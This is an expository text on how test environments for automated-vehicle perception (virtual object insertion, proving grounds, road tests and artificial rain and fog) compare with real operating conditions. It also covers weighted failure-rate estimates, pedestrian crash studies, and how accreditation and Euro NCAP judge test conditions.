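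Régnier and colleagues describe a test at ZalaZONE, a proving ground in Hungary, in which the real sensors and perception software kept running while a computer added virtual objects to their output just before the planning stage. In one scenario, the vehicle responded to a pedestrian crossing in front of it. In another, it followed and overtook another car. The researchers ran both scenarios with a virtual obstacle and then with a real one, saw no difference in the vehicle's behaviour, and concluded that the method was valid.

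That conclusion is reasonable for testing decisions, but it covers only two scenarios and has little bearing on perception. Suppose the planning software starts braking 25 metres from a pedestrian. It would behave the same way whether perception first reported the real pedestrian at 60 metres or at 26. In fog, the system that reported at 26 metres might fail to detect a real pedestrian in time, while a virtual one would still appear in the object list on time.

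Because the perception software at ZalaZONE still processed the real track, this kind of test can reveal false detections, such as one caused by a metal fence. It cannot easily reproduce blocked views, which Petersson and colleagues found in 67 of their 140 crash cases, because a virtual van in the object list does not hide a real dummy from the camera.

Developers can still use object-list insertion to set a requirement for perception. They can add a virtual pedestrian to the list later in each run until the car no longer stops in time. If the car stops in time only when the pedestrian is added at least 35 metres away, a physical test can then check whether the sensors detect a dummy from at least that distance.

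The ZalaZONE tests are based on a concept called scenario-in-the-loop, which also allows for physical targets. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) distinguishes it from vehicle-in-the-loop testing by its use of more real components, such as pedestrian dummies. In *Virtuális módszerekkel támogatott kontrolált tesztkörnyezet kialakítása tesztpályán fejlett vezetési funkciók vizsgálatára*, Tóth and Szalay hold that tests with physical targets on real proving grounds are still necessary.

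### Virtual pedestrians in real camera images

Adding the object to the camera image makes the recognition software find it. Mcity's system can do this too, but Shen, Chandaka and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-on-Wheels*, measured how closely the results matched those with real objects. They used a small electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph on a closed track. For each image, a computer in the vehicle:

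- calculated where the virtual pedestrian or object should appear, using the vehicle's measured position
- estimated the sunlight from the time, place and weather, and drew matching shading and shadows
- compared distances from the stereo camera with the virtual object's distance, so that nearer real objects would hide it
- passed the combined image to the driving software

Shen and colleagues tested two driving systems, one of which had separate stages for detection, tracking and planning. When a virtual pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction, this system collided in 96% of runs, while a human driver watching the same combined images on a screen collided in 8%. They attribute the system's failures to the short time available and to the texture of the walls hiding the pedestrian, which caused missed detections. Object-list insertion could not have revealed these missed detections.

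To check realism, the researchers replaced some virtual obstacles with the real objects they were modelled on. The areas that the software marked as obstacles in the real and virtual images overlapped by 84% on average (shared area divided by combined area). The car stopped without a collision in both cases, but the ends of its paths were about 1.1 metres apart on average. Clouds and light changed while the researchers arranged the real objects, which may explain part of the difference. The check on the recognition software used static obstacles, so it is weaker evidence for walking pedestrians.

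This method tests the software on an altered image, but the camera records only an empty track. If a raindrop on the lens blurs part of the scene, the computer may draw a sharp pedestrian on top of the blur. A virtual car's headlights do not scatter inside the lens or make the camera shorten its exposure, and a virtual reflective jacket does not reflect the real car's headlights. The programmer can imitate each effect, but then the test result depends on how accurate the imitation is.

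The error could be large in fog. With a meteorological optical range (MOR) of 50 metres, a pedestrian 40 metres away should keep only about 9% of their contrast. If the computer drew the pedestrian at full contrast in a real foggy scene, the contrast would be about 11 times too high. The detector might then pass easily, and the developer would not learn how well it performs in fog.

Virtual objects are harder to add when a vehicle has several sensors. If the computer adds a pedestrian to the camera image but not to the lidar data, the lidar will measure empty road at the same spot, and the software might reject the pedestrian as a false detection. A valid test has to add matching signals to every sensor, at the same time and with the right strength. It also has to remove the lidar points that the pedestrian's body would have hidden.

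### Why realistic parts do not prove a realistic result

These tests can give a wrong pass or fail result even though they use a real car on real asphalt. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined this problem in their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 56 only measured the gap, 103 only tried to reduce it, and 76 did both. Fifteen of the 103 included no substantive evaluation, so they give no evidence that their methods worked.

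The studies' metrics fall into four main families: sensor signals and detections, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 61 studies that used at least two families, only nine used three or more, and three of those used all four. A study that measures only image quality cannot show whether a better image changes what the car does. Even measuring all four does not prove that a difference in the image caused a difference in braking.

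Small errors matter most when a test result is close to the pass/fail limit. In *Sim-on-Wheels*, inserting the virtual objects took 98 of the 455 milliseconds between camera image and driving command for the system with separate stages. The vehicle drove at about 2 metres per second, so it moved 20 cm in those 98 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h would move 1.4 metres in the same time.

With the half-second delay and braking of 4 m/s² used in earlier examples, a car needs about 31.1 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it detects a real pedestrian at 32 metres, it stops 0.9 metres short. With the extra 98 milliseconds, it would hit a virtual pedestrian at the same distance at about 7 km/h. The delay would make the test result wrong even if the images were perfect. If the car detected the pedestrian at 45 metres, the same delay would not change the result.

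Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for paired tests, which run the same scenario with virtual and physical objects and count how often the results agree. Suppose a developer runs 100 pairs:

| | Passes with physical objects | Fails with physical objects |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with virtual objects | 90 | 4 |
| Fails with virtual objects | 2 | 4 |

The virtual tests revealed only four of the system's eight failures in the physical tests, even though the results agree in 94 of the 100 pairs. Reporting all four numbers shows these missed failures, which the 94% agreement rate alone does not.

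Cases near the limit are also the hardest to reproduce. Régnier and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers drove a Renault Zoe towards a mannequin and threw a large ball to represent another vehicle. They compared the collision risk that the car's software calculated with the risk in similar simulated scenes, and found a closely matching simulated run for all but one of the real runs. They left out near misses because small changes in speed altered the outcome too much for a reliable match. The agreement therefore applies only to clear collisions and clear misses, where a simulation is least likely to get the result wrong.

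### Two thousand simulated scenarios and two physical runs

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a February 2026 study from the US standards institute NIST, shows what a few physical runs can add to a large simulation. The researchers used five camera detectors to find a stop sign. In simulation, the car always approached at 30 mph, and the detectors' average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car was within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

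The first set of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4) combined cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction. (The paper's text shows 9,726 because a footnote number follows 972.) The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather, altered signs and other obstructions. Fog and low light affected the detectors most. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within about 13.5 metres.

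The paper reports two physical runs in detail. In both, a person standing in front of the sign partly hid it:

- At 10 mph, confidence rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign. At about 10 metres it suddenly dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres.
- At 25 mph, confidence was still close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

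These runs confirm that partly hiding a sign can delay or interrupt its detection on a real road, as it did in simulation. No simulated scenario used the same speeds, so the runs do not show that the simulated size of the effect is accurate. Neither run is described as taking place in fog or rain, so they do not test the simulated results for those conditions. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator, CARLA, simplifies weather and produces clear images even at speeds where a real camera's images would blur.

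The two runs also cannot show that higher speed caused the later detection, because the person may have hidden a different part of the sign in each run. Repeating both speeds with the person on a fixed mark would separate the two explanations. A developer with time for 20 physical runs could learn more by copying 20 of the simulated scenarios exactly, including some in which confidence barely reached 0.75 in time.

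### What the intended roads add

Tests on the intended roads usually begin with a safety driver, who takes over when necessary. Later, the developer may remove the driver and offer rides in a small area or only in good weather. On these drives, the perception system encounters things that nobody thought to put on a test list, such as a mattress on the road or a cyclist carrying a ladder. It also encounters familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, with real materials, reflections and dirt.

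Road driving also shows how often each condition occurs. In the earlier list of 20 test conditions, 15 involved rain because the developer wanted to cover every class of rainfall. Suppose the system misses the pedestrian in three of the rainy runs and none of the dry ones. It has failed 15% of the tests, but if only 2% of its encounters with pedestrians in service happen in rain, and it misses 20% of those, it would miss 0.4% overall. Lambertenghi and colleagues also make the general point that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures occur.

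Liu and colleagues made dangerous manoeuvres more common in their virtual traffic than they are in reality, then corrected for this by giving each resulting crash less weight. If vehicles ran red lights 100 times too often, for example, each resulting crash would count as one hundredth of a crash. A developer could treat fog or glare the same way, but would need to know how often they occur on the vehicle's routes. The developer can find this out by combining weather records with observations from driving the routes.

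The frequencies apply only to the places and seasons in which the vehicle drove. A summer of driving in Phoenix provides almost no information about how often wet leaves cover lane markings in Boston. Observing rare failures also requires driving very long distances. Lambertenghi and colleagues put the distance needed to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

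### What road tests lose

No two drives on a public road are the same. If a new software version detects a pedestrian at a crossing earlier than the old version did, the reason may be that this pedestrian wore a brighter coat. The developer can run both versions on the same recording, but the recording does not change if the new version brakes earlier or steers differently.

The most dangerous cases are largely missing from road tests because creating them would be unethical. Shen and colleagues point out that these are the cases where testing matters most. When such cases do occur, the safety driver often ends them early. If the driver brakes 40 metres from a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. Perception can keep running after the driver takes over, so the developer can still check when it first detected the pedestrian, although the car is then approaching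 more slowly.

Counting driver takeovers is a poor way to measure perception, because a driver has no reason to intervene when the system misses someone standing safely on the pavement. The same fault could matter when the next person steps into the road. Finding such misses requires reference data, which are scarce on public roads. Euro NCAP nevertheless accepts field data for weather and sun glare.

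A closed site can avoid some of these losses. Régnier and colleagues list supervised tests at the final site as an option for vehicles such as closed-site shuttles. The developer of the military-base vehicle could fit satellite receivers to the base's other vehicles and ask some staff to carry receivers too. This would provide reference data during ordinary traffic, which is rarely possible in a city.

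### Waymo's weather tests

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) is the company's own account of how it prepares its robotaxis for winter. It divides the work among several environments:

- On public roads in upstate New York, northern Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, its vehicles drove tens of thousands of miles in varied snow.
- On closed courses, engineers tested extreme situations such as losing grip on ice.
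- In simulation, they continued the work after the snow had melted and created rare events, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.
- In service, the company expands gradually and sets rules for when its vehicles may operate, based on local conditions.

Splitting the tests between a closed course and public roads is sensible because losing grip on a closed course endangers nobody else, while public roads provide many kinds of snow that a machine cannot make. The vehicles also gather weather data as they drive, use it in their own driving decisions, and share it with the rest of the fleet in the same city.

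The account describes a method but does not show how well it works, because it gives no detection distances, pass criteria or comparison between simulated and real snow. Waymo's tens of thousands of miles in snow equal less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million miles it had driven without a human driver by then, so the larger figure is little evidence of performance in snow.

### Tracing a failure met in service

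A driverless car can fail in service without the cause being clear. For example, it might enter a stretch of freeway that a construction crew has closed with cones, signs and parked patrol cars.

The incident would show why "freeway" is too broad an entry in an ODD. A construction crew can change the lanes, signs and permitted route overnight, and a police officer can override all of them. The incident alone would not show whether the sensors missed the cones or signs, or the software recognised them and still chose the wrong path.

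A developer can rebuild such a closure on a proving ground, using the vehicle's recordings to place the cones, signs and parked patrol cars. It can vary the cone spacing, the light and the patrol cars' positions, and record the list of objects the perception system detects in each run. If the list is correct but the car still drives into the closure, the fault is in planning, and virtual traffic is a quick way to test the repair. If the cones or patrol cars are missing from the list, the developer needs to repeat the test with physical ones.

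## How mismatch changes what a test result shows

No test environment matches an ODD exactly. A mismatch matters if it changes what a developer concludes from a test, such as how often the system will miss a pedestrian in service. Writing that rate as a sum over conditions shows where errors can enter the estimate and which of them the developer can correct after the test.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

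Suppose a developer divides the ODD into conditions, such as dry days and rainy nights. Let p(c) be the share of driving that takes place in condition c, and f(c) the share of encounters with pedestrians in which perception fails there. If pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, the failure rate in the whole ODD is

F = Σ p(c) · f(c)

where Σ means adding the products for all conditions. If pedestrians are rarer in some conditions, p(c) should be the share of encounters instead of the share of driving.

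The figures below are invented for illustration. Here a failure is a missed pedestrian.

| Condition | Share of driving, p | Miss rate, f | p × f | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% | 11% |
| Dry night | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 32% |
| Rainy day | 8% | 2% | 0.16% | 25% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 32% |
| Whole ODD | 100% | | 0.63% | 100% |

The system misses 0.63% of pedestrians. A developer who tests only on dry days would measure 0.1%, less than a sixth of the true rate. Rainy nights make up 2% of the driving but about a third of the misses.

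### Wrong frequencies

Test programmes rarely contain conditions in their natural proportions. If the developer made 1,000 runs in each of the four conditions, the system would miss about 131 pedestrians in 4,000 runs, or 3.3%. That is five times the true rate, even though the miss rate for each condition is correct.

The developer can correct this fault by reweighting, which means multiplying each measured miss rate by that condition's share of the ODD and adding the results. This gives 0.63% again.

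Reweighting also lets the developer do more runs in the conditions where they improve the estimate most. For a fixed total, the estimate is most precise when the number of runs in each condition is proportional to p√(f(1 − f)). In the example, 10% of the runs should take place on rainy nights, five times their share of driving. This plan would need about 42% fewer runs to reach the same precision as a plan that follows natural proportions. The developer does not know f in advance, but a rough estimate from a first series of runs would be useful.

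The result is accurate only if the frequencies of the driving conditions are. If rainy nights made up 4% of driving and dry days 68%, the true miss rate would be 0.83%, so the same software could miss a third more pedestrians in a wetter city.

Reweighting also assumes that the test sample for each condition is representative. Suppose the 10% miss rate on rainy nights is an average of 4% on lit streets and 16% on equally common unlit roads. A test on a track with street lighting would measure 4%, and the label "rainy night" would not show that unlit roads were left out.

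### Reproduced conditions that change the failure rate

Suppose the developer tests the rainy day in artificial rain, and the system misses 0.5% of pedestrians instead of the 2% it would miss in natural rain. The reweighted rate is then 0.51%, about a fifth too low. As in the earlier fog-machine example, more runs would not reduce this error.

Errors of this kind can also cancel out. If artificial rain at night raised the miss rate from 10% to 16% while the daytime error remained, the total would be exactly right at 0.63%. The developer would still misjudge the system's weaknesses, and might work on rain at night while neglecting rain by day. A developer validating a test environment therefore has to compare each condition separately.

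### Conditions never tested

If the developer tests everything except rainy nights, the other three conditions contribute 0.43% to the total miss rate. Rainy nights could add between 0%, if the system never missed a pedestrian, and 2%, if it always did. The total therefore lies between 0.43% and 2.43%, a range as wide as the untested condition's share of driving.

Averaging over the tested conditions alone gives 0.43%/0.98, or 0.44%. This figure is correct if the developer removes rainy nights from the ODD. If rainy nights stay in, using this figure for the whole ODD assumes that the system performs as well on rainy nights as it does on average in the other conditions, which is unlikely for a camera.

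The developer can also use the range to estimate how much more testing is needed. If the overall miss rate must be at most 1%, rainy nights, the untested condition, can contribute at most 0.57 percentage points. The system must therefore miss no more than 28.5% of pedestrians on rainy nights. A few runs may be enough to check this if the other rates are accurate.

### What runs without a failure can show

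If a system fails in a share f of encounters, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the developer sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

After 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. A system that missed 2% of pedestrians would pass all 30 runs 55% of the time. Reducing the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. For the rainy nights in the example, nine runs without a failure would reduce the limit below 28.5%.

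The limit applies only to the tested conditions. Thirty successful runs on dry days provide no limit for rainy nights.

The runs also have to vary in ways that affect detection. Suppose the system always misses pedestrians in one of ten equally common jackets and always detects pedestrians in the other nine. If the developer picked one jacket at random and used it for all 30 runs, the system would have a 90% chance of passing every run. Picking a jacket at random for each run would lower that chance to about 4%. Repeating a run exactly checks repeatability but adds little evidence about how the system handles variation within the ODD.

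### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues use the terms "false confidence" and "false alarms" for errors caused by simulation, but physical copies can cause both. The artificial rain that lowers the miss rate to 0.5% gives false confidence, because the system passes a test it might fail in natural rain. A dummy that the software doesn't recognise as a person can cause a false alarm, because the system fails the test even though it would detect a real pedestrian.

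Wrongly passing a system is more dangerous for people on the road, but wrongly failing it can also lead to unsafe changes. To make the system detect an unrealistic test dummy, a developer might lower the confidence score required to report a pedestrian. The system might then report more pedestrians who aren't there and brake for them on public roads.

### Tuning to known tests

A test result becomes less informative when developers use the same test to improve the system. They might train a detector on the standard dummy or adjust a setting until the car stops in every listed scenario. These changes lower the failure rate in the test, but the rate in the rest of the ODD may fall by less or rise.

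This can happen without anyone intending to exploit the test. Suppose a team tries ten software versions, each of which misses 10% of pedestrians, and puts each through 30 runs. If the results are independent, each version has a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes them all is about 35%. The team might release that version as an improvement, although it is no better than the others.

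Developers can't tune the software to test conditions that are kept unused until it is final. A developer can also check for tuning by comparing the score on the known test with the score on an unannounced variation. A much lower score on the variation suggests tuning, provided that the variation is no harder for a system that has seen neither.

Higher ratings can likewise come from better detection or from tuning. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), one in five tested vehicles earned the top rating in the institute's daytime pedestrian test in 2019, and nearly half of the tested systems did two years later. Crash records can help determine whether better detection or tuning explains the increase.

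### IIHS's comparison of crash rates

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) examined whether cars that brake automatically for pedestrians hit fewer of them. Earlier studies had mostly covered one manufacturer at a time. One by IIHS's affiliate HLDI found 35% fewer insurance claims for pedestrian-related injuries for Subarus with the system. Studies of General Motors and Toyota cars found crash reductions of 14% and 16%, which could have been due to chance.

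The full study, attached to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), covers 79 combinations of model and model year from 2017 to 2020. The system was optional on these cars, so Cicchino could compare otherwise similar cars with and without it. Police in 18 US states recorded 1,483 pedestrian crashes involving these cars.

Cars with the system had 24.0 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years, 42% lower than the rate of 41.6 for cars without it. After Cicchino adjusted for car model, driver age and sex, state, year and headlights, the difference fell to 27% (95% confidence interval: 14% to 38%).

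Insurance records do not show how much each car drives in the dark, so Cicchino used a second method, called quasi-induced exposure. It compares pedestrian crashes with crashes that the system should not affect, in this case those in which another vehicle struck the car from behind. For example, if half of the cars struck from behind had the system but only 43% of those that hit pedestrians did, the odds ratio would be 43/57, or about 0.75, which would suggest a 25% reduction in pedestrian crashes.

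The actual reduction by this method was also 25%, based on 646 pedestrian crashes in states with sufficiently detailed records. The table breaks down the result by crash circumstances. A negative number means the system was associated with lower odds of hitting a pedestrian.

| Circumstances | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Dawn, dusk or a lit road at night | −33% | −56% to +1% |
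| Dark road without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit 40–45 mph | −22% | −45% to +19% |
| Speed limit 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

The study found no clear effect on dark, unlit roads. Only about 70 of the crashes happened there, so the data are compatible with anything from a 25% reduction to a large increase. The difference between unlit roads and daylight is better supported (p = 0.03), but Cicchino also compared speeds and manoeuvres, and several comparisons make it more likely that one looks significant by chance.

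The overall reduction of 27% depends on the mix of conditions, just as F does in the formula. When Cicchino excluded unlit roads, speed limits of 50 mph or more and turning cars, the insurance-based method gave a reduction of 49%.

The mix also changes if the aim is to prevent deaths. Dark, unlit roads accounted for 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of fatal ones, according to IIHS and HLDI. To estimate deaths, a developer would have to multiply each term in the formula by the chance that a missed pedestrian dies in that condition.

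### Does the result show a mismatch with daytime tests?

At the time, IIHS rated pedestrian braking only in daylight. A system that works by day but not on unlit roads could still earn a good rating, even though more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads. In the formula's terms, the daytime test would leave out a condition with a high failure rate.

Track tests support this explanation. IIHS repeated its daytime test with eight small SUVs in full darkness on a covered track. Except for a Volkswagen that used only radar, performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams. The Volkswagen did about as well in the dark as by day, but it had the worst daytime result. Since the scenarios and speeds were the same, the lower scores probably came from the lack of light.

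Later in 2022, IIHS introduced a night rating. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top score, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

The crash study alone does not prove that the daytime test was the problem, for several reasons:

- Unlit roads are often fast rural roads, and some systems do not operate at high speeds. Cicchino adjusted for the speed limit but did not estimate the system's effect for each combination of light and speed.
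- Police records do not show whether the sensors missed the pedestrian, the software chose not to brake or the car braked too late.
- The study did not compare each model's test rating with its crash rate, so it cannot show that models with good daytime ratings did badly at night.

More than 70% of the crash-involved cars with the system also had automatic high beams, while most of those without it did not. The high beams should have helped the equipped cars on dark roads, so they do not explain the lack of a clear benefit there.

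A larger study by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road safety agency NHTSA, did not confirm the difference. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) analysed 7,447 crashes in which the front of a car hit and injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone on a device such as a scooter. Light had no statistically significant effect on the share of these cars that had pedestrian braking (p = 0.167), but PARTS estimated that detecting an effect would have taken about 10,900 crashes.

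In the unadjusted figures, unlike Cicchino's, the system's apparent benefit is slightly larger on dark, unlit roads than in daylight. In daylight, cars with the system made up 26.5% of those that hit someone and 32.4% of those struck from behind. On dark, unlit roads, the shares were 22.4% and 28.9%. Equipped cars' odds of hitting someone, relative to being struck from behind, were therefore about 25% lower in daylight and 29% lower on unlit roads.

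These simple comparisons probably overstate the benefit, since equipped cars tend to be newer and may have different drivers. MITRE (2025), which operates the partnership, reported an earlier PARTS analysis that estimated a reduction of only 9% in these crashes. The PARTS data also combine pedestrians with cyclists and cover model years 2015 to 2023, so they do not repeat Cicchino's study exactly.

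The track results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem in the dark than the crash data are. They also come from older cars, and AAA found much better performance at night in its 2025 tests than in its 2019 tests.

### Ways to measure a mismatch

The most direct method is a paired test like the one described for virtual objects, but with the same vehicle and target in real and reproduced weather. Comparing the number of misses can take many runs. For example, a developer would need about 860 encounters in real rain and another 860 in reproduced rain to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 0.5% and 2% at the 5% significance level.

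Comparing detection distances takes far fewer runs than counting misses. If the distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 metres, about 25 runs in each kind of rain give the same chance of detecting a 4-metre difference. A developer could therefore measure distances in a few natural showers, even if counting misses would take years.

Sensor signals can be compared without a detector, as in Xia and colleagues' comparison of artificial and natural rain. Their score for the drops starts with a similarity measure from image processing and is lower if the artificial rain contains combinations that are absent from the natural rain, or if the numbers of drops differ greatly.

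For the lidar, they used recordings from 728 samples of natural rain to define a normal range for the number and brightness of points on a dummy. When an artificial result fell outside this range, they calculated its deviation by dividing its distance from the range by the range's width. For example, if natural rain gave 400 to 500 points and artificial rain gave 550, the deviation would be 50/100, or 0.5. A larger deviation increased the uncertainty in that test path's equivalent rainfall.

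The choice of criteria changed which test paths looked best. Selecting only for high rainfall favoured paths II and III, and adding the drop score favoured I and V. The full method favoured IV and VI, but so did a simple measure of how evenly the rain fell, so the full method gave a better reason for the choice without changing it. Xia and colleagues point out that the lidar results cannot serve as independent validation, because the method already uses them.

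A comparison can miss a mismatch if it measures the wrong signal. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment by Choe and colleagues in which lidar echoes weakened as artificial rain grew heavier, but the number of points on the target hardly changed. A tester who counted only points might conclude that the rain had no effect, even if the software relied on echo strength to recognise lane markings.

A tester can run the same detector on recordings from both environments and compare miss rates, position errors and confidence scores at each distance. The result is more relevant to safety than a comparison of water drops, but it applies only to the detector version tested. A later version might respond to the columns of water under the nozzles, which the earlier version ignored, so the developer should repeat the comparison after major software changes.

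Finally, a tester can calculate a distance between whole datasets. A neural network first converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content and style. The tester then compares how these features are distributed in the two sets. A common measure is the Fréchet distance. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

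The statistical distance between recordings from two days of natural rain is a useful baseline. If chamber recordings are no further than that from natural-rain recordings, the overall difference is within natural variation. However, the chamber's walls could produce a large distance even if its rain matched natural rain exactly. Two sets of recordings could also have the same means and standard deviations even if only one contained the rare scenes in which the detector fails. Researchers have used such distances mainly to compare synthetic images with real ones.

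Recent studies of physical rain have focused on signals. Raisuddin and colleagues compared artificial drops with natural ones in 2025, and Xia and colleagues added lidar data in 2026. Neither study measured how often a complete perception system missed pedestrians in each kind of rain. This gap is important because Lambertenghi and colleagues found, for simulation, that a closer resemblance to real conditions does not show that pass and fail results agree.

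A developer who has measured a mismatch can sometimes correct for it. If the system misses four times as many pedestrians in natural rain as in artificial rain, a miss rate of 0.5% in artificial rain corresponds to 2% in natural rain. The factor may change with the software, the sensors or the rain intensity, so the developer should not assume that it applies to the next version.

### Are harsher tests safe to rely on?

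A developer might argue that a test environment doesn't have to match the ODD if it is harsher. If the failure rate in the test is at least as high as the real rate in every condition, the reweighted total cannot be lower than the real one. In the example, artificial rain that raised the daytime miss rate from 2% to 5% would give a total of 0.87%. A developer who needed a rate below 1% could safely rely on this figure.

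The argument is valid only if the harsher condition is harder for the system, which an instrument reading does not guarantee. Three of five lidars in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber detected a panel better in 120 mm/h of rain than in 90 mm/h, and in the IIHS clothing trial, a Honda slowed less for white clothing when the road lighting was brighter. But Xia and colleagues also cite a Korean study in which lidar data worsened steadily as artificial rain increased from 0 to 50 mm/h. The relationship between measured conditions and system performance therefore depends on the facility, the sensor and the metric.

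A test can also be harsher than the ODD in one respect and easier in another. A chamber may produce denser fog than the ODD contains, but have a plain background and a stationary vehicle. A pass would show that the fog alone did not make the system fail, but not how the system performs in thinner fog on a cluttered street.

Automated vehicles may also behave differently in severe weather. In rain of 80 mm/h, the software might slow the vehicle to 20 km/h, from which it can stop in about 7 metres under the braking assumptions used earlier. In rain of 10 mm/h, the vehicle might continue at 50 km/h and need 31 metres to stop. If it detected a pedestrian at 15 metres in the heavier rain and 28 metres in the lighter rain, it would pass the test in the heavier rain but hit the pedestrian in the lighter rain.

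Tests harsher than the ODD can also indicate problems that the system does not have within it. If the system fails in rain far heavier than its ODD allows, the developer does not know whether it would fail inside the ODD. Making the system sensitive enough to pass could cause more false detections in ordinary weather.

A developer can check whether passing a harsher test implies passing in milder conditions by changing one property at a time. For fog, the developer could test at several densities while keeping droplet size, distance and vehicle speed the same. If the detection distance falls steadily as the fog thickens, and is similar or longer in natural fog of at least one of those densities, a pass in the densest fog is good evidence that the system would also pass in thinner fog of the same kind.

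## How rating bodies and regulators judge test conditions

A developer who trusts a test environment still has to convince outside organisations that it is suitable. An accreditation body checks the laboratory that runs the tests, a rating programme such as Euro NCAP decides which tests count towards a car's score, and an approval authority decides whether an automated vehicle may go on the market. None of them issues a general certificate that a test environment matches an ODD, so each judges the match indirectly.

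### Accrediting the laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. To gain accreditation, a laboratory must show outside auditors that it has competent staff, calibrated instruments and documented methods. Regnier and colleagues explain that each EU member state designates "technical services" to run or supervise vehicle approval tests. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to services that test at their own sites, and ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, applies to those that supervise tests elsewhere.

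A laboratory needs separate accreditation for each regulation or protocol. The French test company UTAC is accredited for more than 30 vehicle tests, including lane keeping, braking and lighting. Auditors return every 15 months, and UTAC must renew its accreditation every five years.

Accreditation is good evidence that a laboratory measures accurately and follows its written method, but weak evidence that its test conditions match the operational design domain. In the fog machine test on the military base, an auditor could confirm that the operators had calibrated their instruments and repeated the procedure correctly, even though the fog covered too little of the distance.

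### PRISSMA's proposals for proving grounds

No standard defines the quality of a proving ground for automated driving, so the PRISSMA project set out good practice that a future approval procedure could adopt. Regnier and colleagues recommend ISO/IEC 17025 as the basis, along with a checklist they call the "5M" method. The laboratory lists the most important variables under five headings, then measures and calibrates them regularly:

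- the people who run the test
- the method
- the vehicle
- the test equipment, such as dummies and driving robots
- the environment, including the track and the weather

They also want a surveyor to measure a new track before it opens and the operator to document its paint and wear. UTAC's measurement laboratory has more than 100 calibration procedures, which suggests how much work is involved.

The proposal mostly specifies what to record, without setting limits that a proving ground must meet. UTAC keeps its procedures confidential, so an outsider cannot check whether its list of variables includes the ones that affect a particular sensor. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that operate test sites, so they know the practical difficulties well but have an interest in rules that their own sites can meet.

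Regnier and colleagues see "no miracle solution" for making tests representative. They recommend comparing different kinds of test, using road results as a reference for track tests and track results as a reference for simulation, and checking that the results are consistent. They are particularly concerned about the small set of standard dummies, which was adequate when a vehicle only had to detect an obstacle and react, but may not be when learned software has to recognise the many kinds of people on real roads.

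The project's own work shows that such a comparison can easily depend on how a scene looks to people. The researchers placed a camera in front of a projector screen and showed it images from a simulator and from real scenes. The simulator's fog barely thickened with distance, so they added motionless smoke and adjusted it with Cerema until it looked acceptable. A detector may respond to differences that people overlook, so measuring an object's contrast at several distances in both sets of images would have been a stronger check.

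Two kinds of test can also agree because they share a fault. If a track test and a simulation both use the shape of the standard dummy, their results may agree and still be wrong for real pedestrians.

### How Euro NCAP scores a scenario

Euro NCAP avoids some of these questions by fixing the test conditions itself. Its 2026 scheme divides the score for each type of frontal collision into three parts, as Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe:

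| Part | What the tests contain | Approximate share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | the basic scenario at a range of speeds and points of impact | 80% |
| Extended range | more difficult cases, such as higher speeds or smaller overlaps | 10% |
| Robustness layers | controlled variations added to the standard range | 10% |

The first two parts form a grid. For a car approaching a braking car, the grid has eleven speeds and seven points of impact, or 77 cells. The previous protocol had four test cases for the same scenario. A manufacturer could tune a car to four cases much more easily than to 77.

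No laboratory could run every cell for every car, so Euro NCAP checks a sample:

1. The manufacturer predicts the result in each cell as a colour. For example, if the car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, and red an impact above 30 km/h. The manufacturer can base its predictions on simulation or its own track tests, or simply state them.
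2. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, leaving out those the manufacturer predicted as red. It usually picks three in the standard range and two in the extended range of each scenario.
3. It also picks one claimed robustness layer at random from those that test the car's decisions, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed. The laboratory adds this layer to the standard-range runs.
4. The laboratory compares each result with the prediction, allowing a difference of 2 km/h in impact speed.

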